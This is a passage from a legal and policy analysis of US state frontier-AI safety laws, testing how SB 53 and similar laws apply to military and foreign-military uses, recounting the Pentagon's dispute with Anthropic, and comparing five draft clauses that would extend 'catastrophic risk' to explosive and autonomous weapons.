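The station bombing is the easiest of the three cases for the state. The victims are in the state, the killer has broken its laws, and no federal agency has asked the developer for anything. A duty to assess the danger and report the attack would not interfere with any military operation.

The case for state authority changes little when a foreign criminal misuses a model. If a militant group overseas used a public model to design a rocket that killed 60 people, the state's interest would be weaker because the deaths happened elsewhere. But the developer sold the same product to everyone, and applying the law requires no judgment about any government. California may also pass incident reports to the federal government, according to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), so a report of this kind would be more likely to help federal defence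 work than to obstruct it.

### A model for the US military

Suppose the Air Force buys a frontier model to help plan drone strikes, and a lawful strike kills 60 people. Because SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity, the developer would have no duty to assess such strikes as a catastrophic risk, even if the state had named conventional weapons. The California State Assembly analysis of September 2025 lists this exclusion among the bill's late amendments. The exclusion removes most of the conflict with federal war powers before a court has to consider it.

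However, the exclusion is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so it does not cover two kinds of critical safety incident that do not depend on that definition. California's law would on its face require a report if the developer lost control of the Air Force's model and one airman was hurt, or if thieves stole the model's weights and someone was injured as a result. Neither proposed clause would worsen this existing problem.

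If a developer's contract with the Air Force forbade it to tell outsiders about accidents, SB 53's clause on conflicting federal contracts would excuse the developer from reporting them to California. In New York and Illinois, the developer would have to rely on the constitutional rules or on the federal laws that protect classified information. Those would very probably override a state's reporting requirement.

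An unlawful strike would, at least formally, fall outside the exclusion. But to penalise the developer for failing to report it, an attorney general would have to persuade a court that the armed forces had broken the law. The court would have to judge the military's own decision, which the *Hencely* majority distinguished from judging a contractor's mistakes. A state would be unwise to try. It would also be odd to expect a supplier to publish its estimate of how likely its customer was to commit war crimes.

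It is also unclear whether the supplier's own work, such as training the model before delivery, counts as "activity of the federal government". The Court said in the wartime milk case, and repeated in *Hencely*, that companies selling to the government do not perform governmental functions. A state could cite this to argue that a contractor's work never counts. But if the only foreseeable deaths are from lawful strikes, the risk still arises from federal activity, whoever wrote the software. The state would have a better claim over risks that the government did not choose, such as a criminal obtaining the military version.

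Developers would still have some routine paperwork. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, which seems to include the Air Force. A developer might therefore have to publish a short transparency report on a new model that only the military uses, though it could redact material for national security. The report must list "generally applicable" restrictions on use, so a term the developer negotiated only with the Pentagon could probably stay private.

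### A model for a foreign military

A developer could sell a model, with US government approval, to an allied defence ministry that then uses it to design cruise missiles. Neither the exclusion nor California's contract clause would help the developer in that case, because both concern only the US government.

Today that gap matters little, since help with cruise missiles is outside the definition unless they carry a CBRN weapon. A named-weapons clause would bring that help within the definition, since the missiles could foreseeably kill more than 50 people in one strike and the model would have contributed to their design. The developer would then have to treat an ally's arms programme as a possible catastrophic risk and publish a summary of its findings, even if the ally fought only in self-defence.

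This case most resembles *Garamendi*. A state would be demanding disclosure about dealings abroad that the federal government had approved, and the people at risk would live in other countries. A court would still look for a clear federal policy that the disclosure obstructed. An export licence alone might not be enough, but a formal agreement on joint weapons development could be. Redactions would reduce the conflict, though they might leave little in the document.

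The method of sale also matters, because the Pentagon often buys American weapons itself and transfers them to an ally. In that case, the developer would have a contract with a federal agency and the transfer would be federal activity, but the ally's later use of the missiles would not be.

State regulation of sales to a hostile military raises fewer diplomatic objections, because federal export law would normally forbid those sales. A state duty to disclose the danger would support federal policy, but an extra state penalty for dealing with a particular country might not, since Congress and the president may want to adjust the pressure on that country, as they did with Burma.

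A comparable-severity clause would make the foreign-military case harder. Besides weapons design, it could cover a model that sorts intelligence, schedules supply flights or translates intercepted messages, if that work materially contributed to a deadly attack. A developer would have to consider nearly every service it sold to an allied army.

A state that lost such a case could still keep part of its clause. SB 53 provides that if one application of the act is invalid, the others stand, so a court could block the duty for approved sales to allies and leave it in force for public models. A legislature could avoid the lawsuit by also excluding foreign military uses that the federal government has authorised.

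### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The federal government objected strongly when a developer set its own limits on military use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. In late February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

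On March 3 Hegseth determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. It could have wound down the contract in the ordinary way, as the administrative law blog Notice & Comment points out, but it chose a rarely used supply-chain statute instead.

The Pentagon issued two designations under different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. A federal court in California temporarily blocked one of them on March 26. The court ruled for the company again in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), which said the government would probably appeal. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court found in August that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

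The other designation went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, which upheld it on September 25, with Judges Katsas and Rao in the majority and Judge Henderson dissenting. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision.

The two courts also took different views of Anthropic's control over its models. In March the California judge found that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running inside the government's secure systems, and the appeals court then asked both sides to address that point, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The appeals majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

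Both rulings can stand because each concerns a different statute. The government relied on this difference in September, when it told the appeals court that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicted with the California decision (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20 Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree, noting that since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). No decision on the request was known by early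 December.

### Why the dispute does not settle what states may require

The Washington case is about which suppliers the Pentagon may exclude, and the California case is about whether the government punished a company for its views. Neither court was considering a state law. A customer can insist on terms in its own contracts, but that does not give it the power to impose them on everyone else. Even if the Pentagon won both cases, a state could still require Anthropic to test its public models for help with truck bombs, and two wins for Anthropic would not give states any power over what the Pentagon buys.

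The dispute suggests how a state duty and a military contract might conflict. Suppose a developer's published framework promised that its models would never choose human targets without a person's approval, and the developer then signed an "any lawful use" contract. Breaking the promise might look like a violation of state law. The developer could reply that the promise concerned lawful federal activity, which the framework did not have to cover. In California, it could also rely on the contract clause, or change the framework and publish its reasons within 30 days.

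A state would face a much harder case if it required developers to keep such limits for every customer, including the Pentagon. The federal government could argue that its "any lawful use" policy is the kind of federal interest that prevailed in *Boyle*. Neither proposed clause would require developers to keep these limits, so Anthropic would remain free to accept or refuse the Pentagon's terms.

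## Possible wordings tested on the same cases

The Constitution leaves states room to widen their definitions for models sold to the public, so the next problem is how to word the change. A legislature can't simply copy SB 1047's comparable-severity clause into the present laws, because their definitions are structured differently from SB 1047's, but narrower clauses can fit. Of five drafts compared on the same cases, a clause on explosive weapons closes the clearest gaps with moderate drawbacks, while a clause on only autonomous weapons closes none of those gaps.

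### Why the old clause does not fit

The first three harms listed in SB 1047 were outcomes, such as mass casualties from a CBRN weapon, and the bill's general clause compared other harms with those outcomes.

The present laws define catastrophic risk by a threshold for casualties or damage and a separate list of what the model must be doing. This structure dates from September 2025, when amendments folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted at the time.

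If a legislature added the old words as a fourth item, the law would refer to an incident "involving a frontier model doing" other grave harms, which makes no sense. The comparison would also fail, because the earlier items now describe conduct rather than harms. For example, giving someone expert help with a nerve agent has no severity to compare until somebody uses the agent.

A drafter could fix the grammar with a phrase such as "engaging in any other conduct that causes harm of comparable severity". But the threshold already sets the required severity, so the phrase would cover almost any disaster above it, and the limits in the three existing items would no longer have any effect. The phrase would cover help with a nerve agent even if the help was not "expert-level", a model's help to a human hacker, and an engineer's reliance on a model's faulty calculation that caused a stadium roof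 to collapse.

If a legislature wants all of this, it should delete the list and define catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of the stated size, so that legislators can see what they are voting for. Putting the general clause outside the threshold instead would preserve the list but strengthen a vagueness challenge.

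### Definitions to borrow

A clause that names weapons needs to define them, and it could use the federal Gun Control Act's definition of a *destructive device*. That definition covers explosive, incendiary or poison-gas bombs, grenades, mines and similar devices; rockets with more than four ounces of propellant; and missiles with an explosive charge of more than a quarter of an ounce. It also covers most guns with a bore wider than half an inch, which includes artillery but leaves out nearly all rifles and pistols. It excludes devices neither designed nor adapted as weapons, such as a quarry's blasting charges. California's Penal Code has a similar definition.

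The federal act that defines "destructive device" also includes destructive devices in its definition of "firearm". A state clause that borrowed the first term but excluded "firearms, as defined in federal law" would therefore exclude the devices it was meant to cover. The drafter would have to exclude rifles, pistols and shotguns by name.

"High-yield explosives" is a less reliable phrase. It is the "E" in CBRNE, the US military's wider version of CBRN, but it does not specify how powerful an explosive must be. Federal storage rules define "high explosives" roughly as materials that a blasting cap can detonate in the open, but they put ordinary mixtures of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil in a separate class, *blasting agents*. A statute that borrowed the storage definition could therefore leave out a well-known truck-bomb mixture, so it is safer to define the device than the chemical inside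 it.

A definition limited to weapons that can each kill more than 50 people would leave out a swarm of small drones, none of which could kill that many alone. The threshold already applies to the whole incident, so the definition of a weapon does not need its own casualty figure.

The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 is the most developed American text on autonomous weapons. It covers a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and it expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. This wording would settle one doubt about supervision under the current crime provision, but it would not cover a drone whose pilot chooses each target.

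### Five drafts

The wordings below are illustrations. No legislature has proposed them.

- *No change*: the definition stays as it is.
- *Explosives clause*: "providing expert-level assistance in designing, building, placing or using a destructive device, or a drone or other vehicle that delivers one".
- *Autonomous-weapons clause*: "providing expert-level assistance in designing, building or using a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, whether or not an operator can override it".
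- *Limited general clause*: "helping a person to carry out an attack intended to kill or seriously injure people or to destroy property, if the help materially adds to what that person could do by other available means".
- *Disclosure duty*: "describing how the developer looks for severe risks outside the definition of catastrophic risk, and stating for each new model which ones it considered and which it assessed". A severe risk would be one that meets the present threshold for casualties or damage.

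The explosives, autonomous-weapons and limited general clauses would each add an item to the definition of catastrophic risk, and so extend every duty that depends on that definition. The explosives clause includes the words "placing or using" because the present phrase, "creation or release", may not cover advice on where to put a bomb.

California would have to make the same change twice, because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk in one place for developers' duties and in another for whistleblower protections. If legislators amended only the first definition, a developer would have to assess whether its model could help with bombs, but an employee who warned of that danger might lack the act's special protection unless the developer had broken the law.

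The disclosure duty would not change the definition. A drafter should require developers to describe their search process in their published framework and give the results in each model's transparency report. SB 53 forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, so a company that described a search it had never carried out would risk a penalty. If the duty appeared only in the transparency report, that ban might not cover a false statement about bombs.

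### Results on five cases

In each case a frontier model contributes materially, and more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries.

| Case | No change | Explosives clause | Autonomous-weapons clause | Limited general clause | Disclosure duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man plans a truck bombing with a chatbot | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered if the model added enough | Listed if the developer considered it |
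| A man directs a swarm of explosive drones, with software that a model wrote | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered if the model added enough | Listed if the developer considered it |
| A man asks a model about ordinary rifles, then attacks a concert | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered | Listed if the developer considered it |
| An engineer relies on a model's mistake and a dam fails | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Listed if the developer considered it |
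| The US Air Force plans a lawful strike with a model | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded only if the draft says so |

The truck bombing is the easiest case for the explosives clause, which covers help with the design and the choice of location. Under the limited general clause, the state would also have to show what the man could have done without the model. Without a published trial on explosives, that would come down to a dispute between experts.

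All of these drafts keep the exclusion for public information, which could prevent either clause from applying if the model had only assembled known facts, as in the Government Accountability Office's test. A legislature could add that a plan for a particular target is not public merely because its parts are public. This addition would also help with CBRN weapons, and it may matter as much as the choice of clause.

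The explosives clause covers the drone swarm because it refers to vehicles that deliver a bomb. Without those words, the developer could argue that its model had helped only with guidance software, not with the explosive. The autonomous-weapons clause doesn't apply because the man picks every target himself. A law with only that clause would therefore not cover the developer, even though the attack does the same damage as an autonomous one.

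The autonomous-weapons clause would apply in other cases, such as help for the Russian team whose drones were meant to choose their own targets, if the risk was large enough. But those drones also carried explosives, so the explosives clause would cover them as well. The autonomous-weapons clause therefore adds only a small group of weapons without explosives, such as a robot that aims and fires a rifle.

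In the concert case, the man learns from the model how to choose, assemble and sight rifles that he can lawfully own. Manuals, videos and gun-shop staff offer the same help, so the model probably adds too little for the limited general clause to apply. The clause might apply if the model also chose his firing position and estimated when the police would arrive. The explosives clause would not cover the attack, however much the model helped. That is a real drawback, but the clause would also give a developer no reason to refuse a hunter's questions.

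The dam failure is an accident, so none of the three new definitions covers it. A comparable-severity clause without further limits would cover it, but developers would then have to consider every use of a model in engineering, medicine and transport where a mistake could kill 50 people, even though other laws already regulate many of those activities. If a saboteur used a model to open the dam's gates, the limited general clause would cover the attack, but the explosives clause would cover it only if he used a bomb.

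In the military case, the existing exclusion keeps lawful federal activity outside the definition, whatever harms the definition lists. But the disclosure duty covers severe risks outside the definition, so it needs its own copy of the exclusion. Otherwise, the duty would require developers to publish what they had considered about military strikes, which the rest of the law does not require.

### False inclusions and costs

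Making no change adds no costs for developers and keeps the three laws aligned. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends this position in its title and recommends that California keep its definition of "frontier" current. OpenAI has endorsed the states' common framework as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Keeping the wording leaves the truck bombing outside the law, so this option is best for someone who thinks models add little to such attacks.

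The explosives clause would wrongly cover some legitimate work, such as missile design for an allied government, unless the legislature excluded foreign military work that the federal government has authorised. It mostly wouldn't cover demolition and mining, because the definition requires a weapon.

The clause's main burden on developers is another set of tests. A developer would need people who understand explosives to write the tasks and grade the answers, and lawyers to keep controlled technical data out of the published summary. Measuring uplift takes more work than looking for failures. The statutes do not require a trial with a comparison group, but a developer that wanted to rely on the exclusion for public information would have a reason to run one.

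The autonomous-weapons clause would cover defensive systems, such as a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, if a malfunction could foreseeably hit a crowded aircraft. It would also be awkward to test, because a developer may not know how autonomous a customer's finished weapon will be. A cautious developer would treat all targeting software as if it were for an autonomous weapon. It would then do much of the work that the explosives clause requires, but the law still would not cover a truck bomb.

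The limited general clause is the broadest of the new definitions. It would again cover help given to human hackers, at least where they meant to destroy something, because the statutes count intangible property and a wiped database could be worth more than $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act's cyber provision suggests that some legislators would welcome that. A legislature that wanted to cover only bombs, fires and sabotage could insert "physical" before "attack", but it should then decide whether a hacker who opens a dam's gates has made a physical attack.

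Its burden on developers is harder to predict. A developer would have to choose which kinds of attack to consider, such as arson, poisoned food, derailed trains and lorries driven into crowds, and then estimate how much its model adds to each. The intent requirement excludes accidents and the uplift requirement excludes routine information, but neither specifies how many kinds of attack a developer must consider.

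The disclosure duty would burden developers least. It requires a search and a few pages of explanation, and leaves the developer free to decide what to test. But it would not require a report after the truck bombing, and a company could meet it with the same cautious paragraphs for every model. Two Illinois provisions would make such reuse harder. Illinois requires summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, so a researcher could quickly find reused text. If the duty sat in the same section of the act, the yearly outside auditor would also have to check compliance.

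### The European version of an open-ended search

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, combines a fixed list of dangers with a search for others. Developers can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the act describes as having *systemic risk*.

The Code requires every signatory to the chapter to examine a fixed list of four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities and harmful manipulation. Each signatory must also draw up its own list of other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. To do this, it considers what is known about the model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, and information from the EU's AI Office and its scientific advisers. It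 then analyses the nature and sources of each risk on its own list and decides which are systemic.

Conventional weapons are not on the fixed list, but a company could still identify a model's help with bombings in the search, as a risk to public security. The company might then exclude that risk at the last step. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and the company could argue that a single bombing meets neither condition.

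A risk that passes that step requires more work than it would under the state disclosure duty. The signatory must write scenarios for it, test the model, set a level of acceptable risk, and reduce the risk if the model exceeds that level. But less of this work becomes public than would under the state duty, because the full reports go to the AI Office and signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

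Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several others signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. There is little public evidence of what signatories have done with the search. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, two months after the Code put it on the fixed list, though it may have done so for other reasons. Anthropic has tested its models on drone software, which is the kind of unlisted danger a search ought to find, but is not known to have done so because of the Code. No signatory seems to have published a search that identified conventional weapons as a systemic risk.

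The fixed list may therefore have influenced companies' published frameworks more than the search has. The same appears to have happened in California. The compliance framework Anthropic published for SB 53 in December 2025 covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, and sabotage or loss of control by models, which is close to the statutory list. This favours naming a weapon if the aim is to have every large developer test for it. A search is more useful for dangers that nobody can name yet, and if it were public, outsiders could at least see which dangers a company had missed.

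### Who could update the definition

SB 1047 had two ways to cover new developments without another vote. A state agency would have issued yearly regulations updating which models the bill covered, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency had no similar power over critical harms, so only the general clause could extend the bill to a new danger.

SB 53 has neither mechanism. An earlier version would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Assembly committee listed removing that power among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The act instead relies on yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, which cover the definitions of models and developers but not the definition of catastrophic risk.

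The factors that the department must weigh show how narrow the review is. They concern the size of models and companies, and include federal and international thresholds, how early a company can tell whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The department must also assess recent evidence "relevant to the purposes of this chapter", so it could mention truck bombs in its report, but the Legislature would still have to act.

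Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for "lack[ing] updateability" and argues that a federal law should let agencies set standards on their own initiative and enforce them. Rulemaking is quicker than legislation and can draw on confidential incident reports. But the power to add any danger to the list would reach nearly as far as a general clause, and developers would have to monitor the agency as well as the statute. A legislature could limit this power by letting the agency add only defined weapons, after a public comment period and with a delay before the change took effect.

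New York has gone further than California by giving its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) the power to make rules. DIGIT is still small. Spangler (2026) reported in September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, that Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer, would join as deputy director and oversee the rollout of the RAISE Act. EconoTimes (2026) reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* that by mid-November the office had opened registration for large developers and the state's Attorney General had announced a separate unit to enforce the act.

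Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls DIGIT's rulemaking authority broad, but the authority has two parts that differ in reach. The office may adopt rules "to implement the provisions" of the act, so it could explain what "expert-level assistance" means or whether blowing up a chlorine tank counts as releasing a chemical weapon. It almost certainly could not add bombs to the legislature's list. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's limits on indoor smoking because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature.

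Under the other part, DIGIT "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that promote safety and transparency. The disclosure duty fits those words well. DIGIT could ask developers which unlisted severe risks they had considered without changing the definition of catastrophic risk. The verb "consider" is a weakness, since a developer could argue that considering a requirement is not imposing one. However, the clause appears under the heading "Rulemaking authority", and Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, read it as part of the power to issue regulations. The act's penalties cover documents that developers must publish "under this article", which arguably includes any that a valid rule requires.

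New York's politics also favour the narrower options. When Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She was writing about the whole bill, but a general clause would be open to the same objection in a way that a defined list of devices would not.

The first recommendations in Illinois are not due until 2029, and a state that wants to add a weapon to the list before then will almost certainly have to amend its statute.

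California may soon have a chance to do so. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Governor Newsom released an expert panel's recommendations, which include baseline safety standards, independent testing of models, and an emergency power to shut down AI agents. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report most safety incidents. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any resulting bill.

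If the Legislature reopens SB 53 for that purpose, adding a clause on explosives would take little time. But the definition of catastrophic risk might then determine when the state can order a shutdown or which standards a model must meet, as well as what a company must disclose. Developers would have more reason to fight over each word, and a limited general clause that is tolerable in a disclosure law might be too uncertain as a ground for shutting down a model. Legislators could avoid this by using the wider definition for assessments and reports and keeping the present one for any new power to intervene.
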